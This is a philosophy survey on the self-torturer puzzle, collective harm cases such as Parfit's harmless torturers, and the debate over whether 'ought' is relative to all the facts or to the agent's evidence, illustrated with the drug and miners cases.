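Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reject this approach. They doubt that a record of Alice's descriptions tracks what she cares about, which may be only how she feels at the moment. They also object that nothing guarantees she will find a turn not worth taking before she reaches the settings where she would give back all the money. If her pain and money could be measured on a single scale, she would be guaranteed to find such a turn first, because a total that starts at zero cannot become negative until some turn has lowered it. Their second objection therefore works only if pain and money do not share a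 scale. They think the two do not, because money can compensate Alice for pain up to a vague limit, beyond which no amount is enough.

Tenenbaum and Raffman also describe a smoker who enjoys each cigarette equally. Suppose each carries an independent 1 in 100,000 chance of starting a fatal cancer. Smoking twenty a day for thirty years would bring the risk to about 89%, which the smoker finds unacceptable, although the risk from the next cigarette seems well worth taking. Nothing about the next cigarette changes as time passes, so orthodox theory appears to allow only always smoking or never smoking. They think a person who smokes a few and then quits can be perfectly rational.

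Their main demand is Non-Segmentation, the principle that someone who faces the whole series must stop before the end, but someone who faces any one of its choices in isolation may turn the dial. They illustrate it with Barry, whose chronic back pain is already as bad as the pain at a high setting of the device. Scientists offer him $100,000 for a single injection that will make his pain worse by an amount he cannot notice. Surely he may accept. Similarly, a self-torturer with amnesia who believed each offer was the only one would not seem irrational in accepting them all.

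On their own account, the self-torturer has a vague project, meaning one that is not complete at any definite moment. Writing a book is another example. An author can skip any particular hour of work and still finish, but cannot skip every hour. The author must therefore work enough over time, although no particular hour is compulsory. Similarly, the self-torturer must stop in time to avoid unbearable pain, although he does not have to stop at any particular setting. This account fits ordinary life well. It also implies that a goal-relative ought applies to a course of action, so one cannot discover what it requires by ranking only the options for the next step.

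The view runs into difficulty when we add up the payments. If $100,000 is ample payment for each of 1,000 steps taken separately, it is hard to see how $100,000,000 could be too little for all of them. Tenenbaum and Raffman have to say that the series is worse than its steps combined. Elson objects, in *Tenenbaum and Raffman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, that if such cases are merely instances of the paradox of the heap, they cannot show that rational choice theory needs radical revision, any more than the original paradox shows that there are no heaps. Tenenbaum and Raffman anticipate this charge, but Elson argues that their defence fails for the self-torturer and for most vague projects. Barry's case is still uncomfortable for orthodox theorists, who must tell him that he may have to refuse a fortune to avoid something he will never notice.

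### The harmless torturers

The same structure appears when a different person takes each step. Nefsky, in *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, retells two cases from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). In one, a thousand torturers each turn up a victim's shock machine by one notch. No single notch seems to change how the victim feels, but together they cause excruciating pain. In the other, ten thousand men are suffering from thirst in a desert, and ten thousand people each have a pint of water to put in a cart. The driver will share the water equally among the men, so each pint gives each man about one extra drop.

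Each torturer can say, "The victim would have been in just as much pain without me," and each person with a pint of water can say that the men will be just as thirsty with or without that pint. If they are right, a theory that ranks acts by how well they further a goal ranks turning the dial equal to leaving it alone, and giving the water equal to withholding it.

Parfit proposed that an act may be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. Nefsky asks what makes an act part of that set, since a torturer who turns a victim's dial by one notch, which makes no difference, can deny being one of those who do the harm. Parfit also held that imperceptible effects can matter morally. If relief is proportional to the water a man drinks, a pint shared among ten thousand men does as much good in total as a pint for one of them. An article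 in the New Statesman, which quotes the philosopher Jeff McMahan's reservations about Parfit's solution, asks whether raising one victim's dial from 0 to 1,000 is really no worse than raising a thousand victims' dials from 0 to 1.

#### Kagan's argument that someone makes a difference

Kagan first separates out cases in which a few acts have large effects. Suppose a butcher orders another crate of 25 chickens whenever customers have bought 25. If 67 people buy a chicken today, none of them makes a difference, because 66 purchases would also have led to two crates. If exactly 150 people buy, each makes a difference, because 149 purchases would have led to one crate fewer. A customer who has no idea how many others will buy has a 1 in 25 chance of affecting 25 chickens, so the expected effect is one chicken's worth of suffering. If that outweighs the pleasure of the meal, the customer should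 not buy.

This reasoning works only if the customer doesn't know that sales are far from any threshold at which production would change. Hedden discusses an example by Mark Budolfson, in which a man prints 20,000 paper T-shirts every month, sells between 14,000 and 16,000, and would print more only if he sold over 18,000. Anyone who knows this can be almost certain that buying a shirt will not change how many he prints. Hedden replies that shoppers have no such knowledge about chickens, and that even experts could not locate the thresholds in a complex market over the long run.

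Kagan argues that a series of steps from no pain to pain can't consist entirely of imperceptible ones. In the example, a torturer has a thousand switches that together cause a victim pain. With none on, the victim answers "no" to the question "Are you in pain?" If each added switch left the victim feeling exactly the same, the answer would still be "no" after the thousandth. But with all thousand on, the victim answers "yes", so at least one switch changes how the victim feels. The change may be very slight. The victim might report mild discomfort eleven times in a hundred instead of ten. Or the victim might be unable to tell 66 switches from 67 by comparing them directly, but find that only 67 feels different from none. A torturer who doesn't know which switches matter therefore risks causing more pain by turning one on, and no benefit offsets that risk.

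#### Nefsky's objections

In a 2011 reply to Kagan, Nefsky disputes the inference from a change in what a victim reports to a change in what the victim feels. As Hedden summarises this objection, the reports might change because of something unfelt, such as tissue damage. And even if two states feel different, the later one does not necessarily feel worse.

She also doubts that there has to be a trigger. If anglers take too many fish from a lake, the population will lose its ability to recover, but there may be no sharp boundary between a healthy population and an unhealthy one. And when an instrument's reading changes, the latest small step need not be the cause. If someone adds one nanovolt at a time to a meter that shows only whole kilovolts, a draught or a jolt may switch the reading from 0 to 1 once the voltage is close enough, and the reading would probably have switched at that moment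 without the last nanovolt.

*Apparent Vagueness and Graded Harms* (2013) answers that "healthy" may be vague while the actual number of young fish is not. Removing each fish, or each small group, can lower that number slightly without crossing any boundary. The last nanovolt on the meter may indeed be irrelevant, but that concerns only the order of events. Given the exact draught or jolt, there is some lowest voltage at which the meter would have switched, and some earlier nanovolt was needed to reach it. This seems right about the meter, but less clearly right about goals that are themselves vague. Nefsky's example is a fair division of water between two communities, where one more drop on either side does not seem to make the division any less fair.

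Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion without relying on what victims report. "Exactly as painful as" is transitive, so if the last state is more painful than the first, some state must differ in painfulness from the one before it, even if the victim cannot tell which. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, likewise finds that the leading theories of vagueness all imply a threshold in every case of collective harm, but adds that the threshold need not be perceptible. If only perceptible differences matter morally, a torturer might cross it without doing any harm that counts. The dispute therefore depends on whether pain can get worse without the sufferer being able to tell, and Hedden's example of the animal gives good reason to think it can.

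Hedden has another argument that does not require locating a threshold. Suppose you are one of the thousand torturers and think the number of others who flip their switches is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 999. The total will be from 1 to 1,000 if you flip yours and from 0 to 999 if you do not. Each total from 1 to 999 has the same probability whether or not you flip, so only the totals 0 and 1,000 affect the comparison. Flipping replaces a one in a thousand chance that the victim feels no pain with a one in a thousand chance of the worst pain the machine can cause, which is worse even if no single switch ever makes a perceptible difference.

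The argument still works when neighbouring states are hard to rank. Hedden imagines that successive switches alternate between burning and throbbing pain of rising intensity, so that no state is worse than the one before, although the last is far worse than the first. Flipping a switch is still wrong by this calculation, provided that one ranks options by their expected value on every admissible way of filling the gaps in the ranking. But the argument depends on the even spread of probabilities, so it doesn't apply to a torturer who knows that exactly 777 others have flipped their switches.

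#### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky (2016), in *The Problem of Collective Impact*, concludes that some acts have no chance of making a difference and many others have only a minuscule one. She looks for a reason to act that does not depend on such chances. People who vote in a large election often think their vote does something towards their candidate's victory, without imagining that it will decide the result. Nefsky thinks they are right, and that an act can help to bring about an outcome that would have happened without it. Some causal contributions are superfluous, so she needs a test for which ones help that does not depend on whether they make a difference. She also argues that the resulting duty is imperfect. People must refrain from driving often enough, but there may be no particular sunny afternoon on which they must leave the car at home.

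If Nefsky is right, theories that rank acts by their effect on a goal overlook the fact that an act can help without making the goal more likely. When the men in the desert are equally likely to get relief whether or not you add your pint, Finlay's formula implies that it is false that you ought to add it. Nefsky would say that adding it can still help. She develops the idea further in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, but Asker (2023), in *The problem of collective impact*, argues that it fails by the standards she has set for other solutions. Asker draws three conditions from Nefsky's criticisms of those solutions and concludes that the appeal to helping meets none of them. The conditions concern how weighty the reason to act is, how widely the solution applies, and how it connects the act to the outcome.

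## Whether ignorance changes what one ought to do

If the back door gives Max a 0.701 chance of escape and the crowd gives him a 0.700 chance, the door is better, but he may have no way of finding that out. Whether he ought to use it depends on which sense of "ought" is meant. The fact-relative sense concerns what is best given all the facts, known or not, while the evidence-relative sense concerns what is best given the evidence available to the agent.

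What one ought to do given all the facts differs from what one ought to do given one's evidence when the evidence misleads about which action is best. Kiesewetter's *“Ought” and the Perspective of the Agent* (2011) describes a doctor whose patient will soon die without treatment. After careful study, she concludes that treatment A will cure him and treatment B will kill him, but the reverse is true. She ought to give B given all the facts, but A given her evidence.

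Someone who thinks only the facts matter can explain this case easily. The doctor ought to give B, but she reasonably believes she ought to give A, so nobody should blame her for giving A. This explanation does not work when the evidence favours an act that the agent knows is not the best one.

### A safe drug and two gambles

Frank Jackson published the best-known case of this kind in 1991. Jill, a physician, must choose a drug for John, who has a minor but not trivial skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without completely curing it. One of drugs B and C will cure it completely and the other will kill John, but Jill cannot tell which is which. In *Ethics and the Question of What to Do*, Risberg (2023) uses the case to ask what people want to know when they deliberate.

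Suppose a complete cure is worth 100, relief 90 and death 0. For simplicity, suppose also that drug A is certain to bring relief and that B and C are equally likely to be the cure.

| Drug | Value if B is the cure | Value if C is the cure | Expected value | Chance of being the best drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 90 | 90 | 0 |
| B | 100 | 0 | 50 | 0.5 |
| C | 0 | 100 | 50 | 0.5 |

Almost everyone agrees that Jill should give John drug A, which has the highest expected value. Yet she knows that A is not the best drug, because one of the other two would cure him completely. Drug A has the highest expected value as long as relief is worth more than the halfway point between death and a complete cure.

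The last column shows why people who lack information should not always do whatever is most likely to be best. If Jill followed that rule, she would have to choose between B and C and run a 50% chance of killing a man with a skin complaint.

### Ten miners in one of two shafts

Donald Regan described a case with the same structure in 1980. Carr (2016), in *Deontic Modals*, gives a version in which floodwater is about to reach ten miners, who are all in shaft A or all in shaft B. The rescuers think the two equally likely and have enough sandbags to block only one shaft. Blocking a shaft keeps it dry but sends all the water into the other, drowning anyone there. If they block neither, both shafts will half fill and only the miner lowest down will die.

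| Act | Saved if the miners are in A | Saved if they are in B | Expected number saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Block B | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 9 | 9 |

It seems that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft, although they know that blocking one of them would save everyone. It also seems that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one shaft or the other, it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block A or ought to block B. That contradicts the judgement that they ought to block neither.

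Carr distinguishes conservative and revisionary responses. A conservative response keeps the standard account of "ought" and holds that the argument equivocates because the context changes between its sentences. A revisionary response alters the account, so that supposing the miners are in A rules out the possibilities in which they are in B and can also change how the acts rank. Someone who believes in fact-relative oughts needs neither response, because they can accept the argument as it stands and deny that the rescuers ought to block neither shaft.

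### Facts, evidence and context

G. E. Moore and Judith Jarvis Thomson defended the fact-relative view, which philosophers usually call objectivism. Peter Graham defended it for moral obligation in 2010. On this view, Jill ought to give whichever drug is the cure, and the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in.

Supporters of the evidence-relative view, or perspectivism, hold that Jill ought to give drug A. H. A. Prichard, a forerunner of the view, argued in 1932 that duties depend on what the agent believes. Kiesewetter objects that people could then escape a duty by refusing to believe an inconvenient truth, however strong the evidence for it. Later versions therefore appeal to evidence instead. *What Kind of Perspectivism?* (Kiesewetter 2018) examines a leading example, Michael Zimmerman's Prospective View. On this view, an option is obligatory if and only if it maximises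 "prospective value", which the agent's present evidence determines.

Björnsson and Finlay (2010) argue in *Metaethical Contextualism Defended* that every normative "ought" is relative to a body of information and to an end or standard, and that the speaker's context supplies both. They therefore reject the choice between facts and evidence. The fact-relative ought is the limiting case in which the information consists of every truth. "Jill ought to give drug A" is true given what Jill knows, and "Jill ought to give drug C" may be true given all the facts, so the two claims do not conflict.

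Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane offer a rival account, relativism. On their view, "the rescuers ought to block neither shaft" has the same content whoever says it, but its truth depends on the information of the person assessing it. The rescuers can be right to call the claim true even though someone who knows where the miners are would be right to call it false.

Kiesewetter accepts that "ought" can have several senses but denies that this ends the dispute. Jill can consistently believe that she ought to give drug A relative to her evidence and ought not to give it relative to the facts, but she cannot rationally intend both to give it and not to give it. So one sense of "ought" must settle her decision, and philosophers can still disagree about which information that sense depends on.

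These views are also hard to test against people's intuitions. Carr notes that philosophers often stipulate an "objective ought" and a "subjective ought" and then consult their intuitions about sentences containing these terms. Such intuitions may mix the stipulated meanings with the ordinary meaning of "ought", which varies with context.

### Whether an ought must be able to guide

The main argument for the evidence-relative view starts from the purpose of ethics. Jackson grants that physicists may leave it unclear how people should act on a theory, but says that in ethics "the passage to action is the very business" of the subject. If Jill cannot identify the cure, a theory on which she ought to give it does not help her choose.

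Moore's answer for ordinary ignorance is that people can be guided by justified beliefs about what they ought to do, even if some of those beliefs are false. That covers the doctor with misleading evidence but not Jill. She knows that, in the fact-relative sense, she ought not to give drug A, so she has no justified belief that she ought to.

Kiesewetter argues that accepting the fact-relative view would even lead Jill to choose badly. Most philosophers agree that a rational person intends to do what they believe they ought to do. If Jill accepts the fact-relative view, she must believe that she ought not to give A, so rationality would require her to withhold the only safe drug. Thomson later proposed a compromise, that what one ought to do depends only on facts that some human being could know. Kiesewetter replies that the same problem arises if Jill learns that somebody knows which drug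 is the cure but she has no idea who that is.

Moore, Thomson and Graham separate what people ought to do from what they deserve blame for. Jill would deserve blame for gambling with John's life, even if she happened to pick the cure. Kiesewetter accepts that she would, but asks how Jill herself is supposed to decide to give drug A.

A defender of the fact-relative view can answer by taking into account how serious each possible mistake is. Say that the shortfall of an act is the difference between its value and the value of the best available act. Giving drug A is certain to fall short by 10. Giving B or C has an even chance of falling short by 100, which makes an expected shortfall of 50. A conscientious person will accept a small wrong for certain to avoid a grave risk of a terrible one. This method always agrees with expected value, because

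expected shortfall of an act = expected value of the best act, whichever that is − expected value of this act.

The first term on the right is the same for every act, so the act with the smallest expected shortfall has the highest expected value. For the miners, the expected shortfall is one life for blocking neither shaft and five for blocking either one.

If this reply works, both sides recommend the same conduct and disagree about whether Jill "ought" to do what she sensibly does. But on the fact-relative view, Jill knowingly does what she believes she ought not to do, so the view's defenders must deny that doing so is always irrational.

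They might instead say that Jill's ignorance is one of the facts, and that she ought to give drug A in light of all the facts. Kiesewetter doubts that anyone can sensibly weigh a fact about the drugs against a fact about what Jill knows of them. If the fact that C is the cure counts, it is hard to see how her not knowing it could make A the better choice.

Way and Whiting's *Perspectivism and the Argument from Guidance* identifies the crucial premise of the argument from guidance: a person ought to do something only if they are able to do it for the reasons that make it what they ought to do. If drug C is the cure, Jill can give it to John, but she cannot give it for the reason that it is the cure. An objectivist can accept that a person ought to do only what they are able to do, yet reject this stronger condition. Fox (2019) argues that recent attempts to reconcile the fact-relative view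 with guidance fail because they all assume that, if the view is true, a normative theory can at least sometimes guide action correctly.

The evidence-relative view does better than its rival in Jill's case, but evidence-relative oughts do not always guide people either. For Kiesewetter, a person's evidence consists of the facts they would take into account if they used their rational capacities properly. Someone who is tired or bad at arithmetic can therefore have evidence that supports one act and sincerely conclude that it supports another.

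Risberg concludes, more radically, that the question of what to do is not about what one ought to do in any sense of "ought". People answer it by forming an intention, not by discovering a truth, and it can remain open even for someone who knows every truth about what they ought to do. If Risberg is right, we cannot fault the fact-relative view for failing to settle Jill's decision, because no theory of "ought" could settle it. But this requires rejecting the natural thought that people who ask themselves what they ought to do are trying to decide what to do.

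### Carrier on moral truth and warranted belief

Goal Theory also distinguishes facts from evidence. In the 2011 post, Carrier says that "I ought to do x" can be false even when a person is warranted in believing it. He compares this to belief in a round earth. If the earth were flat and all the evidence for its roundness were forged, people would have been warranted in thinking it round, but mistaken. Similarly, someone who later learns the relevant facts may conclude that a past act was morally wrong, and others will typically forgive it.

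For Carrier, moral truth is fact-relative, while warrant depends on evidence. He gives the example of a surgeon, who may use the best technique they know while recognising that a better one may exist, and who would switch to it on learning of it. He also applies the distinction to war, where both sides may be warranted in believing that they are in the right, and neither need be culpable, although at least one is mistaken.

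The distinction fits the surgeon but not Jill. A fully informed Jill would give John the cure, so the moral truth is either that she ought to give drug B or that she ought to give drug C. Jill is warranted in believing this, and in believing that giving drug A is not what she morally ought to do. Carrier advises people to come as close as they reasonably can to being rational and informed. Jill has already done so and still does not know which drug is the cure.

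Clarke's version of the theory offers two possible solutions. On that version, wrongness comes in degrees, so Jill could minimise expected wrongness by choosing drug A. But this advice does not follow from the definition of a right act, since the fully informed Jill would not choose A. Alternatively, if "sufficiently informed" means knowing only what Jill could reasonably find out, the imagined Jill would choose drug A, and that choice would be morally right. Goal Theory would then be an evidence-relative theory, and Carrier could no longer say that moral truth follows from the facts regardless of what people are warranted in believing.

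### Advice from someone who knows more

Suppose a colleague who knows that C is the cure tells Jill, "You ought to give C." This is surely good advice, and it seems true. Yet when the colleague speaks, Jill's evidence still favours drug A. The evidence-relative view therefore seems to imply that the advice is false, while the fact-relative view implies that it is true.

The argument raises a real problem for the evidence-relative view, but it does not show that oughts depend on all the facts. Björnsson and Finlay describe an adviser who knows more than the rescuers but still doesn't know where the miners are. The adviser has learned that trying to block shaft A will fail, half flooding both shafts and drowning one miner. She has also learned that leaving both shafts open will drown all ten miners if they are in B and none if they are in A. Blocking B will work as the rescuers expect.

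| Act | Expected number saved, on the rescuers' information | Expected number saved, on the adviser's information |
|---|---|---|
| Block A | 5 | 9 |
| Block B | 5 | 5 |
| Block neither | 9 | 5 |

The adviser should tell the rescuers that they ought to block A, even though the adviser knows one of the other two acts would save all ten. On the fact-relative view, this excellent advice is false. Good advice depends on better information, which may still be far from complete.

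Linguists and philosophers of language still use such cases as evidence about the meaning of "ought". In *A Partition-Based Semantics for Deontic Modals* (2026), a rescuer concludes "I ought to block neither shaft", and a better-informed adviser answers "No, you ought to block shaft A." The "no" suggests that the two speakers disagree. If each were talking only about what their own information favours, both could be right, and the adviser would have no reason to say "no".

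#### Evidence at the time of action

Some defenders of the evidence-relative view say that an adviser anticipates a truth that the advice itself will bring about. Someone giving directions does this by saying "You want to go left at the light" to a driver who does not yet want to turn left. Kiesewetter finds this account unsatisfactory because it implies that the advice is false when given.

Kiesewetter's own solution is that a person ought to do something at a time t if and only if they ought to do it relative to the evidence available to them at t. What Jill ought to give tomorrow therefore depends on the evidence she will have tomorrow. By then she will have heard that C is the cure, so her colleague's statement today that she ought to give it is true. Jill can also correctly say that she was wrong to think she ought to give A. Kiesewetter argues that Zimmerman's Prospective View gives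 an implausible account of advice because it uses the agent's present evidence instead.

The solution has some surprising results when Jill doesn't hear or doesn't trust the advice. If her colleague is out of earshot, she ought to give drug A. If she hears the advice but has good reason to distrust it, she again ought to give A, since for all she can tell, C might kill John. If her distrust is unjustified, she ought to give C, because evidence that she unreasonably ignores is still available to her.

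The hardest case for Kiesewetter's view is a bystander who knows that C is the cure but refuses to say so. On this view, the bystander could tell Jill, "You ought to give A," and the remark would be true. Kiesewetter replies that it would be misleading but not false, because people assume that advice is based on the best information the adviser can share, and the bystander's is not. The reply is fair, but it makes the truth of the remark depend on the bystander's silence, which many people will find hard to accept.

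#### Advice without a shared question

Björnsson and Finlay consider a similar proposal, on which a speaker's "ought" is relative to the fullest information the agent can or will acquire before having to act, but they do not think it solves the whole problem. Suppose a rescuer judges that they ought to block neither shaft, and a physicist who knows that the miners are in shaft A flies in by helicopter. On this proposal, the rescuer's judgement would have been true if the physicist had stayed silent, and the physicist makes it false by telling the rescuer where the miners are. It is odd to describe this as helping the rescuer answer their question correctly.

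Björnsson and Finlay give a numerical example. Suppose the physicist's information is complicated. With it, the rescuer has a 0.99 chance of correctly concluding that they ought to block A, and a 0.01 chance of wrongly concluding that they ought to block neither. Without it, the rescuer is certain to judge correctly that they ought to block neither. Sharing the information lowers the chance of a correct answer from 1 to 0.99 but raises the expected number of survivors from 9 to 9.99, so the physicist clearly should speak. Björnsson and Finlay conclude that people deliberate to protect what they care about rather than to reach true beliefs about what they ought to do. Good advice helps them do that, even if it concerns a different proposition from the one they were considering.

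They must still explain why the physicist can say "No" to a claim that was true on the rescuer's information. They answer that people often respond to something other than what a speaker strictly asserted. If someone says "I was told that Sally stole the money", a listener may answer "Yes, that's true, she did", confirming that Sally stole the money rather than that the speaker was told so. Once better information is available, nobody cares what the rescuers ought to do on the old information, so the physicist who says "No" is rejecting the rescuer's decision and the claim that would now support it.

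The example of Sally shows that replies can work this way, but not that replies to "ought" claims do. Kiesewetter objects that Björnsson and Finlay still have to deny that advisers answer the question the agent was asking. But relativism has the same difficulty, as Björnsson and Finlay had already argued against Kolodny and MacFarlane. A rescuer may know that, relative to the miners' own information, the right act is to block the shaft the miners are in, but knowing this does not help the rescuer choose. So it is not enough for an adviser and a rescuer to assess the same proposition, because the adviser also has to give the rescuer better information.

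### Why people look for evidence

The need to gather evidence seems at first to favour the fact-relative view. If what Jill ought to do depends on the facts, she has an obvious motive for research, because she does not yet know what she ought to do. If it depends on the evidence she already has, she can work out that she ought to give drug A and need not learn anything more.

But an evidence-relative theory can count gathering evidence as another option. Suppose a test would identify the cure, but the delay would be as bad as losing 4 points of value. Testing and then giving the cure is worth 96, whichever drug is the cure. Giving drug A at once is worth 90. On her present evidence, Jill ought to order the test. She should skip it only if the delay would be as bad as losing more than 10 points, the difference between a complete cure and relief.

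The fact-relative view has more difficulty with the same case. If C is the cure, giving it immediately is worth 100 and testing first is worth 96, so on this view Jill ought not to order the test. The view explains why she wants to know which drug is the cure but implies that she ought not to find out. Its defenders can say that a conscientious doctor would test anyway, since the expected shortfall of testing is 4 and drug A's is 10. This reply again relies on the difference between what Jill ought to do and what a conscientious person in her position would do.

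Kiesewetter holds that what one ought to do depends on one's evidence at the time of action, which explains why Jill can still wonder today which drug she ought to give tomorrow. This view does not by itself require her to investigate, because if she refuses the test, her evidence tomorrow will still favour drug A, and A will be the drug she ought to give. Kiesewetter must therefore add that she ought to order the test today, which the expected values already imply.

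Björnsson and Finlay use the same preference to explain both advice and the search for evidence. The rescuers want the miners to live, and can protect them better if they know where the miners are. That knowledge would let them save ten miners instead of nine, so they should not search for so long that they expect to lose more than one miner to the rising water.

### The miners and Finlay's formula

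Finlay's end-relational theory can rank acts relative to any body of information. It gives a fact-relative verdict when applied to all the facts, and an evidence-relative verdict when applied to what the agent knows. It can even use false beliefs, as when someone says what Theseus ought to do "given what he believes". Finlay counts it as an advantage that these verdicts agree when a person's beliefs are complete and accurate.

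The formula gives an unwelcome result in the miners case if the goal is for all ten to survive. Each act starts with a probability of one third.

| Act | Chance that all ten survive | Probability of the act, given that all ten survive | Chance that at least nine survive | Probability of the act, given that at least nine survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Block B | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
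| Block neither | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |

If the goal is to save all ten miners, blocking either shaft is equally likely to succeed, so there is no particular shaft that the rescuers ought to block. But they must block one or the other, because blocking neither cannot save everyone. Finlay accepts that this is correct relative to that goal, and "To save all ten miners, we ought to block neither shaft" does sound false.

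Finlay answers that people who say the rescuers ought to block neither shaft have another end in mind. When speakers do not state an end, listeners supply the outcome that the relevant person most prefers to pursue, given how much they value it and how likely they are to achieve it. Most people would rather pursue a certainty of saving at least nine than an even chance of saving all ten. Blocking neither shaft best serves that end, as the last column shows. Finlay adds that if someone asks why the rescuers ought to leave both shafts open, it is natural to reply "in order to save at least nine", but not "in order to save all of them".

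This gives the right verdict, but the formula only identifies the best means to "at least nine" after people have settled on that end by weighing lives against probabilities. Finlay attributes this weighing to the speaker's psychology, not to the meaning of "ought". Competent speakers differ in how much risk they will tolerate, so Finlay thinks the meaning of the word should not commit them to maximising expected value. That is reasonable as a claim about language, but anyone who wants to use the theory to decide what the rescuers ought to do still needs an account of how they should choose their end.

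One such account, which Finlay discusses and attributes to Nate Charlow, replaces an end that no act can guarantee with the strongest weaker end that some act can. The rescuers cannot guarantee that all ten miners will survive, but they can guarantee that nine will by leaving both shafts open. The account fails if leaving both shafts open has only a 95% chance of saving nine, because doing so is still sensible even though no act then guarantees anything. It also fails if leaving both shafts open is certain to save exactly one miner. The strongest end the rescuers could guarantee would then be that at least one survives, so on this account they would have to leave nine to die instead of taking an even chance of saving all ten.

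Another answer, from Björnsson and Finlay, is that the rescuers have ten separate concerns, one for each miner's life. They say a single concern for saving all ten would commit the rescuers to gambling on one shaft. Suppose nobody knows who is lowest down, so each miner is equally likely to be the one who dies if both shafts stay open. Any given miner then has a 0.9 chance of surviving if the rescuers block neither shaft and a 0.5 chance if they block either one. With that miner's survival as the end, the formula gives a probability of 0.47 to blocking neither shaft and 0.26 to blocking each one. All ten ends support blocking neither, so the rescuers need not weigh one end against another.

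This method also gives sensible results in the two altered cases. If leaving both shafts open has a 95% chance of saving nine miners and otherwise saves nobody, each miner has a 0.855 chance of surviving, which is still better than the 0.5 chance from blocking a shaft. If leaving both open saves only one miner, each has a 0.1 chance, and the rescuers ought to block a shaft. The method works because the expected number of survivors is the sum of the miners' individual chances of survival. When those chances are equal for all ten, the act that is best for one miner also saves the most on average.

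This approach stops working once the rescuers know which miner is lowest down. If both shafts stay open, that miner is certain to die and the other nine are certain to survive. If the rescuers block one shaft, the lowest miner has an even chance. Leaving both open is then the best way to save each of the nine, but blocking one is the best way to save the lowest miner, so the rescuers again have to weigh conflicting ends.

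### How information makes and breaks ties

If the goal is to save all ten miners, blocking A and blocking B tie only because the rescuers do not know where the miners are. If they learn that the miners are in A, blocking A becomes certain to save all ten and every other act is certain to fail, so they ought to block A.

New information can also create a tie, even if the goal stays the same. In Finlay's example, Theseus begins with a 0.5 chance of saving his compatriots through door A and a 0.3 chance through door B, so he ought to choose A. He then learns something that lowers the chance for A to 0.25, so he ought to choose B. If it had lowered the chance to exactly 0.3, the doors would have tied.

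Ties become common when someone knows everything, at least if the goal is all-or-nothing and the facts already fix what each act would lead to. Every act then has a probability of success of either 1 or 0, and all the acts that would succeed are equally good. Take Max's original chances of escape, 0.80 by the door, 0.60 through the crowd and 0.10 if he stays put, and suppose that whether one act would work is independent of whether the others would. On his evidence, he ought to use the door. The full facts could turn out in several ways:

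| What the full facts are | Probability | What Max ought to do, given all the facts |
|---|---|---|
| Two or three of the acts would succeed | 0.524 | Take one of the successful acts, but none in particular |
| Exactly one act would succeed | 0.404 | Take that act |
| No act would succeed | 0.072 | Nothing, relative to escape, because he cannot escape |

With complete information, Max would therefore have several acts tied for best, instead of a single best act, more than half the time. It would help him escape, since he could avoid every act that was going to fail. But a theory that says people ought to take the best act is less likely to single out one act for someone who knows everything than for someone who is guessing.

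These ties depend on the kind of goal and on whether some events are a matter of chance even given all the facts. If some are, the door and the crowd may still have different probabilities of success. If Max wants to stay free for as long as possible, one successful act may also be better than another. In the earlier example, success meant 10 days of freedom if he used the door, 20 if he went through the crowd and 60 if he stayed put. If all three acts would succeed, he ought to stay put, even though staying put had the lowest expected value on his evidence.

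Options can therefore tie in fact, on the evidence, in both ways or in neither. The table compares the door and the crowd, assuming that each is better than staying put both in fact and on Max's evidence.

| | The door and the crowd tie on Max's evidence | The door is better on Max's evidence |
|---|---|---|
| **They tie in fact** | Fact-relative view: he ought to take one or the other. Evidence-relative view: the same. Contextualism: the same, on either body of information. | Fact-relative view: he ought to take one or the other. Evidence-relative view: he ought to use the door. Contextualism: "Max ought to use the door" is true given his evidence and false given all the facts. |
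| **One is better in fact** | Fact-relative view: he ought to take the better one. Evidence-relative view: he ought to take one or the other. Contextualism: he ought to take a particular one given all the facts, but not given his evidence. | Fact-relative view: he ought to take the better one. Evidence-relative view: he ought to use the door. Contextualism: he ought to use the door given his evidence, and the better one given all the facts. |

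When the options are in fact equally good but Max's evidence favours the door, he might carelessly choose the crowd and escape just as surely. The fact-relative view implies that he did nothing he ought not to have done, so its defenders can criticise him only for recklessness. The evidence-relative view implies that he ought to have used the door, even though it would have gained him nothing.

Suppose one of two options is in fact better, but Max's evidence supports both equally. The evidence-relative view allows him to choose either, while the fact-relative view requires him to take the better one, which he cannot identify. A friend with more information might tell him which it is. If nobody could ever find out, the fact-relative view implies that he has a duty nobody can know about.

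## Whether there can be duties that nobody can know

On the fact-relative view, Max ought to choose the door, with a 0.701 chance of escape, over the crowd, with a 0.700 chance, even though he cannot find out that the door is better. Many philosophers think nobody can have such a duty. They accept a principle called Access, on which an act is obligatory only if the person who would perform it can know that it is.

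Access differs from the more familiar principle that "ought" implies "can". *I Ought, Therefore I Can* (Vranas 2007) defends a version of that principle on which people are obligated to do only what they have the ability and opportunity to do. Max has both, because he is standing in front of an unlocked door. "Ought" implies "can" therefore allows that he ought to use the door, but Access rules this out if he cannot know that he ought to.

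Whether Access allows Max's duty depends on what "can know" means. A test of about 3.3 million escapes by each route would probably show that the door is better. Access therefore allows the duty if people can know whatever a large enough experiment would reveal, but not if they can know only what they could find out before they have to act. On either reading, nobody could know a duty that depended on a difference too small for any possible test to reveal.

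### Greensboro and the burnt will

The best-known case for unknowable duties comes from *Unknowable Obligations* (Sorensen 1995). You face two buttons and have no way of knowing which is which. One will save the city of Greensboro. Pushing the other will destroy it, and so will doing nothing. Sorensen says you ought to guess correctly and push the button that saves the city. A defender of Access will say that you ought to push one of the buttons, because doing nothing is certain to destroy the city, but that you have no duty to push either one in particular. Under both answers you would pick a button and push it, so the case alone does not show which is right.

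Sorensen also argues that Access would let people escape their duties by staying ignorant. This "dumbs down ethics", in a phrase quoted in *Access and Unknowable Obligations* (Bondar 2022). Suppose an heir suspects that a will requires a donation to charity, and burns the only copy without reading it. The heir can now never know of a duty to donate, so if Access is true, the heir no longer has that duty and may keep everything.

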